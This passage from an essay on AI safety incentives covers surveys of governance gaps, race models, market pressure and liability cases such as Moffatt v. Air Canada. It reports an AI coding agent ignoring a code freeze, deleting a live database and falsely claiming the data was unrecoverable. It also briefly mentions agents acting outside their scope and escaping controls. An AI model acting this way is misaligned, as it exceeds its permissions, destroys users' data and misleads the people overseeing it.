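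A jump of 27 points in a year is hard to explain if a lack of expertise was holding organisations back. Few can have hired or trained enough specialists in that time, so many probably already had people who could do the checks but hadn't asked them to. Alternatively, the checks may be shallow. The question doesn't cover who carries out the assessment or what they look for, so an organisation whose staff fill in a one-page form could truthfully answer yes.

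BSI, the UK's national standards body, asked about skills more directly in an August 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in seven countries, reported in *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025). Some 57% said their whole organisation had the skills to use AI tools effectively in daily tasks. Only 34% had a dedicated AI training programme, 30% had a formal process for assessing where AI might introduce new vulnerabilities, and 28% knew what data their business used to train or deploy its tools.

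The leaders may be right about the skills, but an employee can be good at getting a useful draft out of a chatbot without knowing how to test the chatbot. Problems arise when a leader assumes that people who use AI well can also control it, and the survey didn't cover that assumption. BSI also has an interest in the subject, because it publishes a standard for managing AI and certifies companies against it.

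### Surveys that compare confidence with controls

Other surveys compare organisations' confidence with their controls more directly, but most of the sponsors sell such controls. One widely repeated comparison comes from Optro, formerly AuditBoard. According to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026), 58% of business leaders believe their governance controls are keeping pace with AI adoption, but only 18% have active measures to reduce the risks.

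Chambers (2026), in *Closing the AI oversight gap*, reports that 18% of companies have active mitigation covering "most or all" of the AI risks they have identified. The other 82% are not necessarily doing nothing, because a company that has dealt with half of its known risks falls outside the 18%. So might a company that looked unusually hard for risks and now has a long list to work through, while a company that identified a single risk and fixed it would be included.

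The two percentages may also describe different groups of people. Khaleej Times notes that Optro's findings combine four surveys from February 2025 to May 2026. The 18% comes from Optro's *The AI oversight gap*, which covered 822 decision-makers in the United States, Canada, Germany and the UK, but the 58% may come from one of the other surveys.

The answers varied with the respondent's job. Chambers, an adviser to Optro, reports that 25% of security staff and 23% of risk staff said their organisation mitigated most or all of its identified risks, compared with 15% of compliance staff and 10% of internal auditors. The comparison is rough because these people mostly work for different companies. Still, internal auditors, whose job is to check whether controls work, were the least convinced.

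Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* shows the sharpest contrast between confidence and practice. The analyst firm EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating AI agents. Of these leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents "least-privilege" access, the minimum the task requires.

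Because the same respondents gave both answers, we can calculate a range for the overlap. If 94% are confident and 67% lack the control, between 61% (94 + 67 − 100) and 67% are confident without it. The same calculation for BSI's survey gives at least 27% who believe their staff have the skills but have no formal process for assessing AI risks. The calculation would be meaningless for Optro's figures if they come from different samples.

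Cequence sells products that control what agents can do, so it benefits if companies believe they have a problem. Respondents who limit their agents' access less formally may also have had good reason to be confident. But Global Security Mag reports that 65% of the organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, with 29% reporting measurable harm to the business and 36% a near miss. These answers are also self-reported, though a security chief has no obvious reason to invent an incident.

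Christopher Steffen of EMA, one of the people behind the survey, argues that most organisations are aware of the risk and have policies, but fail to enforce them when an agent acts. In Security Magazine, Cequence's own security chief, Randolph Barr, suggests that the confidence usually reflects compliance. Staff follow an approved procedure and assume that this makes the agent secure. This is also a failure of knowledge, though a narrow one, because these organisations know about the danger but are mistaken about whether their procedure prevents it.

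"Don't know" answers are probably the closest these surveys come to measuring missing knowledge. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 57% of respondents had moderate or high confidence in how they limited their agents' identities and access. A third didn't know how often their organisation replaced the agents' passwords and keys. Some of them may have been the wrong people to ask, since no single team was in charge of agents' access.

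In other organisations, the knowledge exists but doesn't reach the person who makes the decision. *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed*, a Help Net Security article on a study by the software company Veeam, reports that chief executives are far more confident than their security and technology chiefs that the company knows about every AI system it uses. Hiring another specialist would not help if the chief executive doesn't consult the specialists already there.

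In an AuditBoard survey, 44% of respondents named unclear ownership as an obstacle to governing AI, 39% named insufficient internal expertise and 34% named limited resources (*New Research Finds Only 25 Percent of Organizations Report a Fully Implemented AI Governance Program*). Accounting Today's *For AI governance, execution lags far behind ambition* gives a sample of 412 decision-makers for what appears to be the same survey. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts, similarly warns that cost and limited organisational capacity can delay existing fixes. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

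Many managers also know that their controls are poor. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. More than half said that their AI could act without routine review, and 87% said that their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control it. Many also wanted faster approval. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading company information to an AI app, adding, "I understand the security implications." That manager knowingly accepted a risk, and more expertise would not change that.

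### Replit's deleted database

The surveys can't show whether a missing safeguard would have required new knowledge, but a well-documented incident might. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an application by describing what he wanted in plain English. By his public account, he had ordered a freeze on all changes, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried to restore it anyway and succeeded.

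Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. Within days he announced that Replit had begun automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. He also promised easier recovery from backups and a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

These are ordinary software practices. Programmers have long worked on a copy of the database so that a mistake doesn't damage the real one, and companies restrict who can alter live data for the same reason. An engineer who knew nothing about language models could have prevented the deletion with the usual protections against a programmer typing the wrong command.

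Using those practices here did require knowing something newer, that an instruction to an agent only makes some actions less likely. A read-only setting on a database, by contrast, blocks every attempt to change it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, but someone used to ordinary software could easily mistake it for a lock. Anyone who understands the difference can apply the old rule about junior programmers to the agent, and would also check the backups themselves before believing the agent's answer about recovery.

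The expertise explanation therefore fits Replit's customers better than Replit itself. Many people choose such a product because they can't program, and they have no reason to know that developers keep separate databases for development and production. Replit's professional engineers do know this, and the speed of the fix suggests that they had little to learn. They may not have expected an agent to ignore a code freeze, or the company may have put other work first, but the public accounts don't show which.

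Ordinary software practice would not catch every failure, however. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly refuses applicants paid in a foreign currency. It could do this even with minimal access, a separate test database and perfect backups, while running only commands the bank had authorised. To find the error, somebody at the bank would have to know that such applicants exist, include enough of them in the test and recognise a wrong refusal.

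## The competition explanation: how a race rewards less safety work

Suppose every AI company had the skilled testers the bank lacks and knew exactly how dangerous its systems were. According to the competition explanation, many would still do too little safety work, because a company that waits may lose its market to a rival that doesn't.

Researchers study such situations with game theory, which models how competitors act when each takes the others' behaviour into account. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. The bank is probably not in a race, since a rival that automates its loan decisions a month earlier gains very little. The theory fits frontier developers better, and perhaps software firms that compete to sell banks the first loan-assessment agent.

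### A simple model of a race

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, on the assumption that precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

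A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and *μ* equally likely. A large *μ* means capability matters much more than cutting corners. For example, suppose a team could save two months by dropping all its precautions. Then *μ* is 5 if the most capable team could be up to ten months faster than the least capable, and 1 if it could be only two months faster.

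Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because nobody knows how hard powerful AI is to build. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

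*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would double, from 0.25 to 0.5. But either team could then do better by cutting its precautions slightly, so full safety is not an equilibrium. Telling the teams about the danger would change nothing, because they already know the risk and account for it when they choose *s*.

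### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. For *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
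| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the table, risk rises with the number of teams and with enmity (*e*), and it is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ to win. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can raise its safety until these are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*. With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together, which lowers this limit.

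More teams don't always make the race more dangerous, however. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams cut their precautions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to show that sharing the prize works like lowering enmity. If *e* = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If every team has promised to give half of any winnings to good causes, and values each donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps, the leader's safety level rises to 0.48. Losing is less bad under this arrangement, so the leader's rival has less reason to take risks to catch up.

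### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Several recent models describe a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company splits limited resources between speed and safety. If more companies divide the same total resources, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

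Giving each company more resources also brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger depends on how many companies are competing. When there are few, they expect to benefit from achieving AGI, and extra resources make a disaster less likely. Above a critical number of companies, extra resources make a disaster more likely. A government that restricts computing power in a market with few competitors could therefore make AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

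Beyond the critical size, companies also race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of earning the winner 100 and a 60% chance of making every company lose 100, whoever builds it. Building it is worth −20 on average to the winner, but staying out is worth −60 if a rival is going to build it anyway. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda as saying that companies have reason to keep racing because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. The model could explain why some AI executives warn about AGI and ask for regulation while investing billions in building it.

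*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, gives the opposite result about the number of competitors. In its model, players choose how far to take an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Whether more companies mean more danger therefore depends on how the race works, and merging companies would not always be safer.

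### When rivals slow down together

In both the Armstrong model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time, so each can slow down if the other does too. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research and institutions, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

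The companies can race at top speed, or pace themselves to match progress on safety. Let *g* be the rate of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

| Risk of disaster | Possible equilibrium |
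|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both companies get if they race together. If the risk is below this limit, racing is more profitable than pacing, and any agreement to pace collapses. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because it also falls behind, so it will slow down alone only if the risk is above the upper limit. Between the limits, each company will pace if it expects the other to, and race otherwise.

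The risk needed to stop a race can be very high. If racing added ten percentage points a year to both companies' profit growth, they would race at any risk of disaster below about 10% a year, a level most people would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care only about their own profits, and note that companies that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily.

Competition and underestimation can also reinforce each other in this model. If the true risk is 15% a year, the two companies could agree to pace themselves, but they will race if both believe it is 5%. Better information about the risk would help these companies, though not the teams in the Armstrong model.

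Pacing also requires each company to notice quickly when the other speeds up. If a company can hide a new model for long enough, it can build a large lead before its rival responds, and pacing may collapse. Information about rivals helps here because a company that can respond over time can use it to deter its rival from racing. Armstrong and colleagues found such information dangerous, but in their model a team makes a single choice and uses the information only to decide how much safety to give up.

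*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the risk of catastrophe affects every company's payoff and cancels out of each company's decision about when to deploy, so even an enormous risk deters nobody. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh seems to be over whether holding back makes a company safer. It does for the leader in their model, because the risk depends on how far the leader has advanced. But a company gains no safety by waiting if its rival will soon deploy something equally dangerous.

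Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race could speed up development. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, this period lasts 18 months. If all three kept to the same limit on the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable, it would last 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition to match it, so the model can't show that real companies race this fast.

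Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one company would slow the others. In Gan's model, the race also disappears if every company immediately publishes all its findings on how to make models more capable, because nobody can get ahead. In practice, companies that release models openly keep some research private and publish the rest late.

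### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Competition can also make companies too slow to deploy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two companies that can each deploy a system now or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and a company can withdraw an unsafe one. The companies use similar technology, so if one system is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too.

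Suppose two software firms have built loan agents on the same model. If one deploys, the other can watch for complaints before it risks its own reputation. Each may therefore wait for the other, even if the two would earn more together if both deployed and learned from the results. But the first to deploy also wins customers who will find it hard to switch, and it collects data that improves its product. These advantages can tempt both firms to deploy before they have finished testing.

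Which temptation is stronger depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. For a given first-mover advantage, companies deploy too early when this probability is fairly low and too little when it is higher. When it is higher still, companies don't deploy, whether they compete or cooperate. "Too early" and "too little" are relative to what would maximise the companies' combined profits. The best outcome for society can be different, because companies pay for only part of the harm they cause.

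For some parameter values, a company rushes only because it expects its rival to rush, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. It is more common when companies learn more from private testing than from watching a rival, because a company then learns little by letting the other go first.

Their model suits products that a firm can withdraw, such as the loan agent, but is less useful for understanding the irreversible disasters in the AGI models.

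### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. Their main regressions cover 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step and Unsafe development one and a half. Each player also earned points for the round:

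| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the game with language models, points out that a losing player kept the points from each round and faced no setback.

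Under these rules, a little unsafe play is well rewarded even when the maximum risk is 90%. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe earns 9 points and half the prize, or 59 in total. Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win, but carries a 10% chance of a setback. It earns about 99 on average, while choosing Unsafe every time earns only about 12.

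Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later, to test whether a lower maximum risk would make a larger difference.

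They then looked for other patterns, so the findings that follow are exploratory. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. After a participant had chosen Unsafe, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing it again.

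The pattern could also have causes other than fear of falling behind. Since only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at little risk and earn more points. In a real AI catastrophe, the losers of the race would suffer too. And because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show whether competition makes people take more risks. Pham and colleagues tried races with three to five language models and found no consistent effect of adding competitors, though language models may not play as people or companies would.

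### How a race selects the most optimistic company

Most of these models assume that companies know how dangerous their systems are. If companies have to estimate the danger, the one with the lowest estimate tends to release first, because it sees the least reason to wait. A race can therefore favour underestimates even if the estimates are right on average, as happened with the hundred banks that assessed the same loan agent.

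Suppose five companies could each release a similar system that would cause $100 million of harm on average. Each company estimates the harm with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $30 million. On average, the lowest of the five estimates is about $65 million, or 1.16 standard deviations below the true figure. With ten companies, the lowest is about $54 million, or 1.54 standard deviations below. If the company with the lowest estimate releases first, more competitors make the estimate behind the first release more optimistic, even though no company has become worse at estimating.

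If the system's benefits are worth $80 million, nobody should release it. A single company would wrongly release it about 25% of the time. With five companies, the chance that at least one does so is 77%, and with ten it is 95%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for the group, even if all of them want what is best for everyone.

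The curse can occur without rivalry, but rivalry makes it worse. Once the most optimistic company has released its system, companies with more accurate estimates may release theirs to keep their customers, much as participants in the experiment tended to follow a rival's Unsafe move. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of unsafe activity can be an equilibrium.

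A race favours optimists less when other factors also affect who releases first. Often the first to release will be the company whose engineers finish first. If differences in engineering progress affect the release date as much as differences in the estimates do, the first company's estimate is only about 0.82 standard deviations too low on average. If differences in progress matter three times as much, the estimate is about 0.37 standard deviations too low. Both figures assume that engineering progress is unrelated to the estimates.

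Sharing information can weaken the effect considerably. If the five companies average their estimates and all act on the result, they wrongly release the system only about 7% of the time. But this works only if they share their evidence honestly, and a company may prefer to hide flaws in its own system or exaggerate the danger so that its rivals hold back. A company can also correct for the effect by itself. If it is the only one that wants to release, it should suspect that its estimate of the danger is too low, though it may not know whether the others are worried about safety or behind schedule.

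Sharing helps much less if the companies' errors have a common source. For example, the companies may all rely on the same evaluation, which misses a fault. Their estimates will then be close together, so the most optimistic company won't stand out, but all the estimates will be too low. Averaging them would leave the common error in place and might make the companies more confident.

### Whether safety work costs speed

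Most race models assume that safety work slows a company down or uses resources that could have made it faster. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the trade-off between safety and performance as inherent, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how the severity of the trade-off affects the risks countries take. In the Armstrong model, a small enough trade-off can lead teams to choose full safety. With five teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, they do so once *μ* reaches 5. This means that if capability can put one team up to ten months ahead of another, dropping every precaution must save no more than two months.

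Making AI safer probably takes extra money and effort. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies have to collect better data, test their systems and study the possible effects on society. A safer product is also harder to design because it has to meet more constraints. Safety work delays release if the same people and money could have built a less constrained product sooner.

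By contrast, the Tech Policy Press opinion piece *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* argues that safety testing is too cheap to slow down rich AI companies. This is plausible for work that many people can do at once. For example, fifty reviewers could check 30,000 of the bank's loan decisions in two and a half weeks. Money helps less when each step depends on the last, as when engineers have to find a fault, fix it and test the system again. A company also cannot hurry a trial meant to show what goes wrong over several months.

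Safety work can also improve the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident. For example, Replit took only days to announce the separation of development databases from live ones, which customers wanted. Protection against a very rare catastrophe is harder to sell because customers can't see it working. The paper also argues that frontier developers neglect research on such catastrophes, and cites accounts of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

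Companies may be able to do some safety work by giving up revenue rather than speed. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, so it can increase safety research by serving fewer customers. However, this reduces risk much less than slowing down does. In his main example, requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A common limit on all companies' capability research reduces that chance to 4%, because safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive. These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety knowledge grows.

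Even when safety work delays a product, the delay may not matter much. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market later can learn from the first company's research and mistakes, which sometimes outweighs the advantage of being first. A bank might prefer the second loan agent on the market if experience with the first has already shown which applicants such agents misjudge.

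## The opposing view: customers and liability already make deployers careful

According to the opposing view, most deployers are careful without anyone ordering them to be, because mistakes lose them customers and lead to refunds and lawsuits. A bank might, for example, wait for the second AI loan agent on the market so that other banks discover the faults of the first. If so, failures in the news are a poor guide to how organisations generally behave, because nobody writes about a firm that tried an agent, disliked the results and kept it away from customers.

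### Slow adoption where errors are costly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to build products on new models and reorganise their work around them. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan adds that these bottlenecks delay harms as well as benefits.

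Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes a list they had compiled of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs. They think safety is a major reason, since a complex model is harder to test under every condition it might encounter. They also expect organisations to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones. They argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

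If managers generally underestimated the difficulty, they would probably have handed over high-stakes decisions faster than this. But organisations can be slow for reasons other than caution. As the essay itself recounts, factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. A bank with its loan records in three incompatible databases will be slow to automate even if its managers are reckless.

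One of the essay's own examples shows customers using a seriously flawed product even though they had a great deal to lose from its errors. The software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases.

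Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety is good for business, citing self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and was about to shut down when they wrote, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit with a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla's outcome was still unclear. Four companies are too few to show that caution caused success, and Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator, rather than its customers, acted against it by taking away its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that markets are always enough. They say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, for example in meatpacking and mining, where companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others until regulation stopped them.

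In July, Narayanan (2026) still considered the AI-as-normal-technology framework correct in *What will be left for us to work on?*, unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. But after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their controls, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They still think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce.

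This admission matters more for developers than for banks, because an unreleased model has no customers who could leave. The argument about banks could still hold, but it can no longer assume that organisations take obvious precautions unprompted. Kapoor and Narayanan also want policymakers to clarify that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. If that still needs clarifying, liability has probably not restrained those companies much so far.

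### How competition can raise spending on safety

In the race models, competitors cut safety work to move faster. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a different situation, in which accidents cost a company money and safety work doesn't slow it down. One developer supplies a model to several competing firms, such as five software firms that sell loan agents to banks. The developer decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add and how much to sell. Its cost per unit is

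*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *k* is the amount of safety data the firm collects and *n* the amount the developer uses. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the developer's data suits the firm's task less well. Accidents cost the firm more if *b* is high, and extra data prevents them faster if *β* is high. The remaining cost, *a*, is what the firm would pay per unit with a perfectly trained model.

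A safer product lowers a firm's costs, so it can sell more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. The firm counts them as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are partly a transfer from one company to another. Each firm therefore has a stronger reason to invest than the industry would have if it coordinated safety spending to maximise joint profit. With *m* firms whose products are interchangeable to a degree *γ* (from 0 to 1), the incentive is stronger by a factor of

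(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*).

For five firms with *γ* = 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If *β* = 1, the safety level rises with the square root of the incentive, so each firm's level is about 53% above the one that maximises industry profit.

That is a low standard, however. In the same example, the firms' safety level is about 3% below what would be best for companies and consumers together, even when the harm consumers suffer in accidents is left out. More competitors can also mean less safety. Going from two firms to five lowers the safety level each chooses by about 17%, because each has a smaller share of the market over which to spread the cost.

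The developer's safety work improves all five products at once, but the developer collects only part of the benefit through access fees. If it captures half of each firm's gain through a fixed fee and *ρ* = 0.5, it does only a quarter of the safety work that would maximise industry profit. The firms would all be better off paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. As long as the firms do some safety training themselves, they make up the shortfall and the products are no less safe, but all five pay for work that the developer could have done once. In practice, a small software firm without skilled testers may not be able to make up the shortfall.

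Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only lesser errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more data. It also assumes that firms know what accidents will cost them. With *β* = 1, a firm that estimates this cost at a quarter of its true value chooses half the safety level it otherwise would. The model therefore shows how well-informed firms would behave, but gives no evidence on whether real deployers are well informed.

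### Falling trust in automated checks

If customers punish failures, deployers should become more cautious after experiencing some. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat that seem to show this. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations that deploy agents said they allowed some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or were building towards this within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

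The August survey suggests a possible reason. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that in the past year an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. A company with that experience has good reason to put a person back in charge of approvals, but by then the failure has already affected its customers.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy agents. If July's group was about the same size, the 95% interval for the fall is roughly 7 to 31 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The larger problem is that the surveys covered two separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. August's group included more people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). Plumb points out that the share also fell among those people,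 from 88% to 61%, and concludes that the change in respondents does not fully explain the shift.

Other answers make that conclusion doubtful. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and it is hard to believe that so many companies adopted them that quickly. The two groups of respondents probably differed in ways that their job titles don't capture. The share who expected human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment barely changed, from 31% to 30%. One month's change between two different groups can't establish that deployers are becoming more careful. Later surveys would have to show the same change, preferably among the same organisations.

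The August answers are more useful on their own. Of the organisations that deploy agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. If the opposing view is right, a careful deployer would begin this way.

### What liability adds

Courts can make an organisation pay for harm even if no customer leaves. In many cases the victim has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. One common test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, treats an organisation as negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a bank could pay $20,000 to have staff review its agent's letters, and this would prevent a 10% chance of a $500,000 loss to customers. The expected loss is $50,000, so the review is worth its cost, and it is also in the bank's own interest if the bank would have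 to pay for the loss.

But the argument depends on the bank's own estimate of the risk. If its managers wrongly put the chance of the loss at 1%, they will expect the review to save only $5,000 and will skip it. They may be held liable later, but the threat of liability won't have corrected their estimate.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied ordinary negligence principles to a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. A page linked from the same answer said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's application and later argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him.

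The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not base its decision on how the chatbot worked, so a deployer probably can't escape a similar claim by pointing out that its model is unpredictable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) examines the open question of whether developers and deployers should be liable for agents whose behaviour they cannot fully anticipate.

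Air Canada had to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for 15 months, which few people would do for that amount. If a chatbot misled 1,000 customers in the same way and ten of them won, the airline would pay about $8,000 for $650,000 of harm. A company might fix the chatbot to avoid bad publicity, but the damages alone give it little reason to.

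Legal pressure on frontier developers grew in 2026. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into incidents involving the company's models. Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence and does not establish that anyone broke the law. Bonta also joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in asking Congress for urgent regulation, which suggests they don't expect existing law to be enough.

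### Harm that customers and courts do not deter

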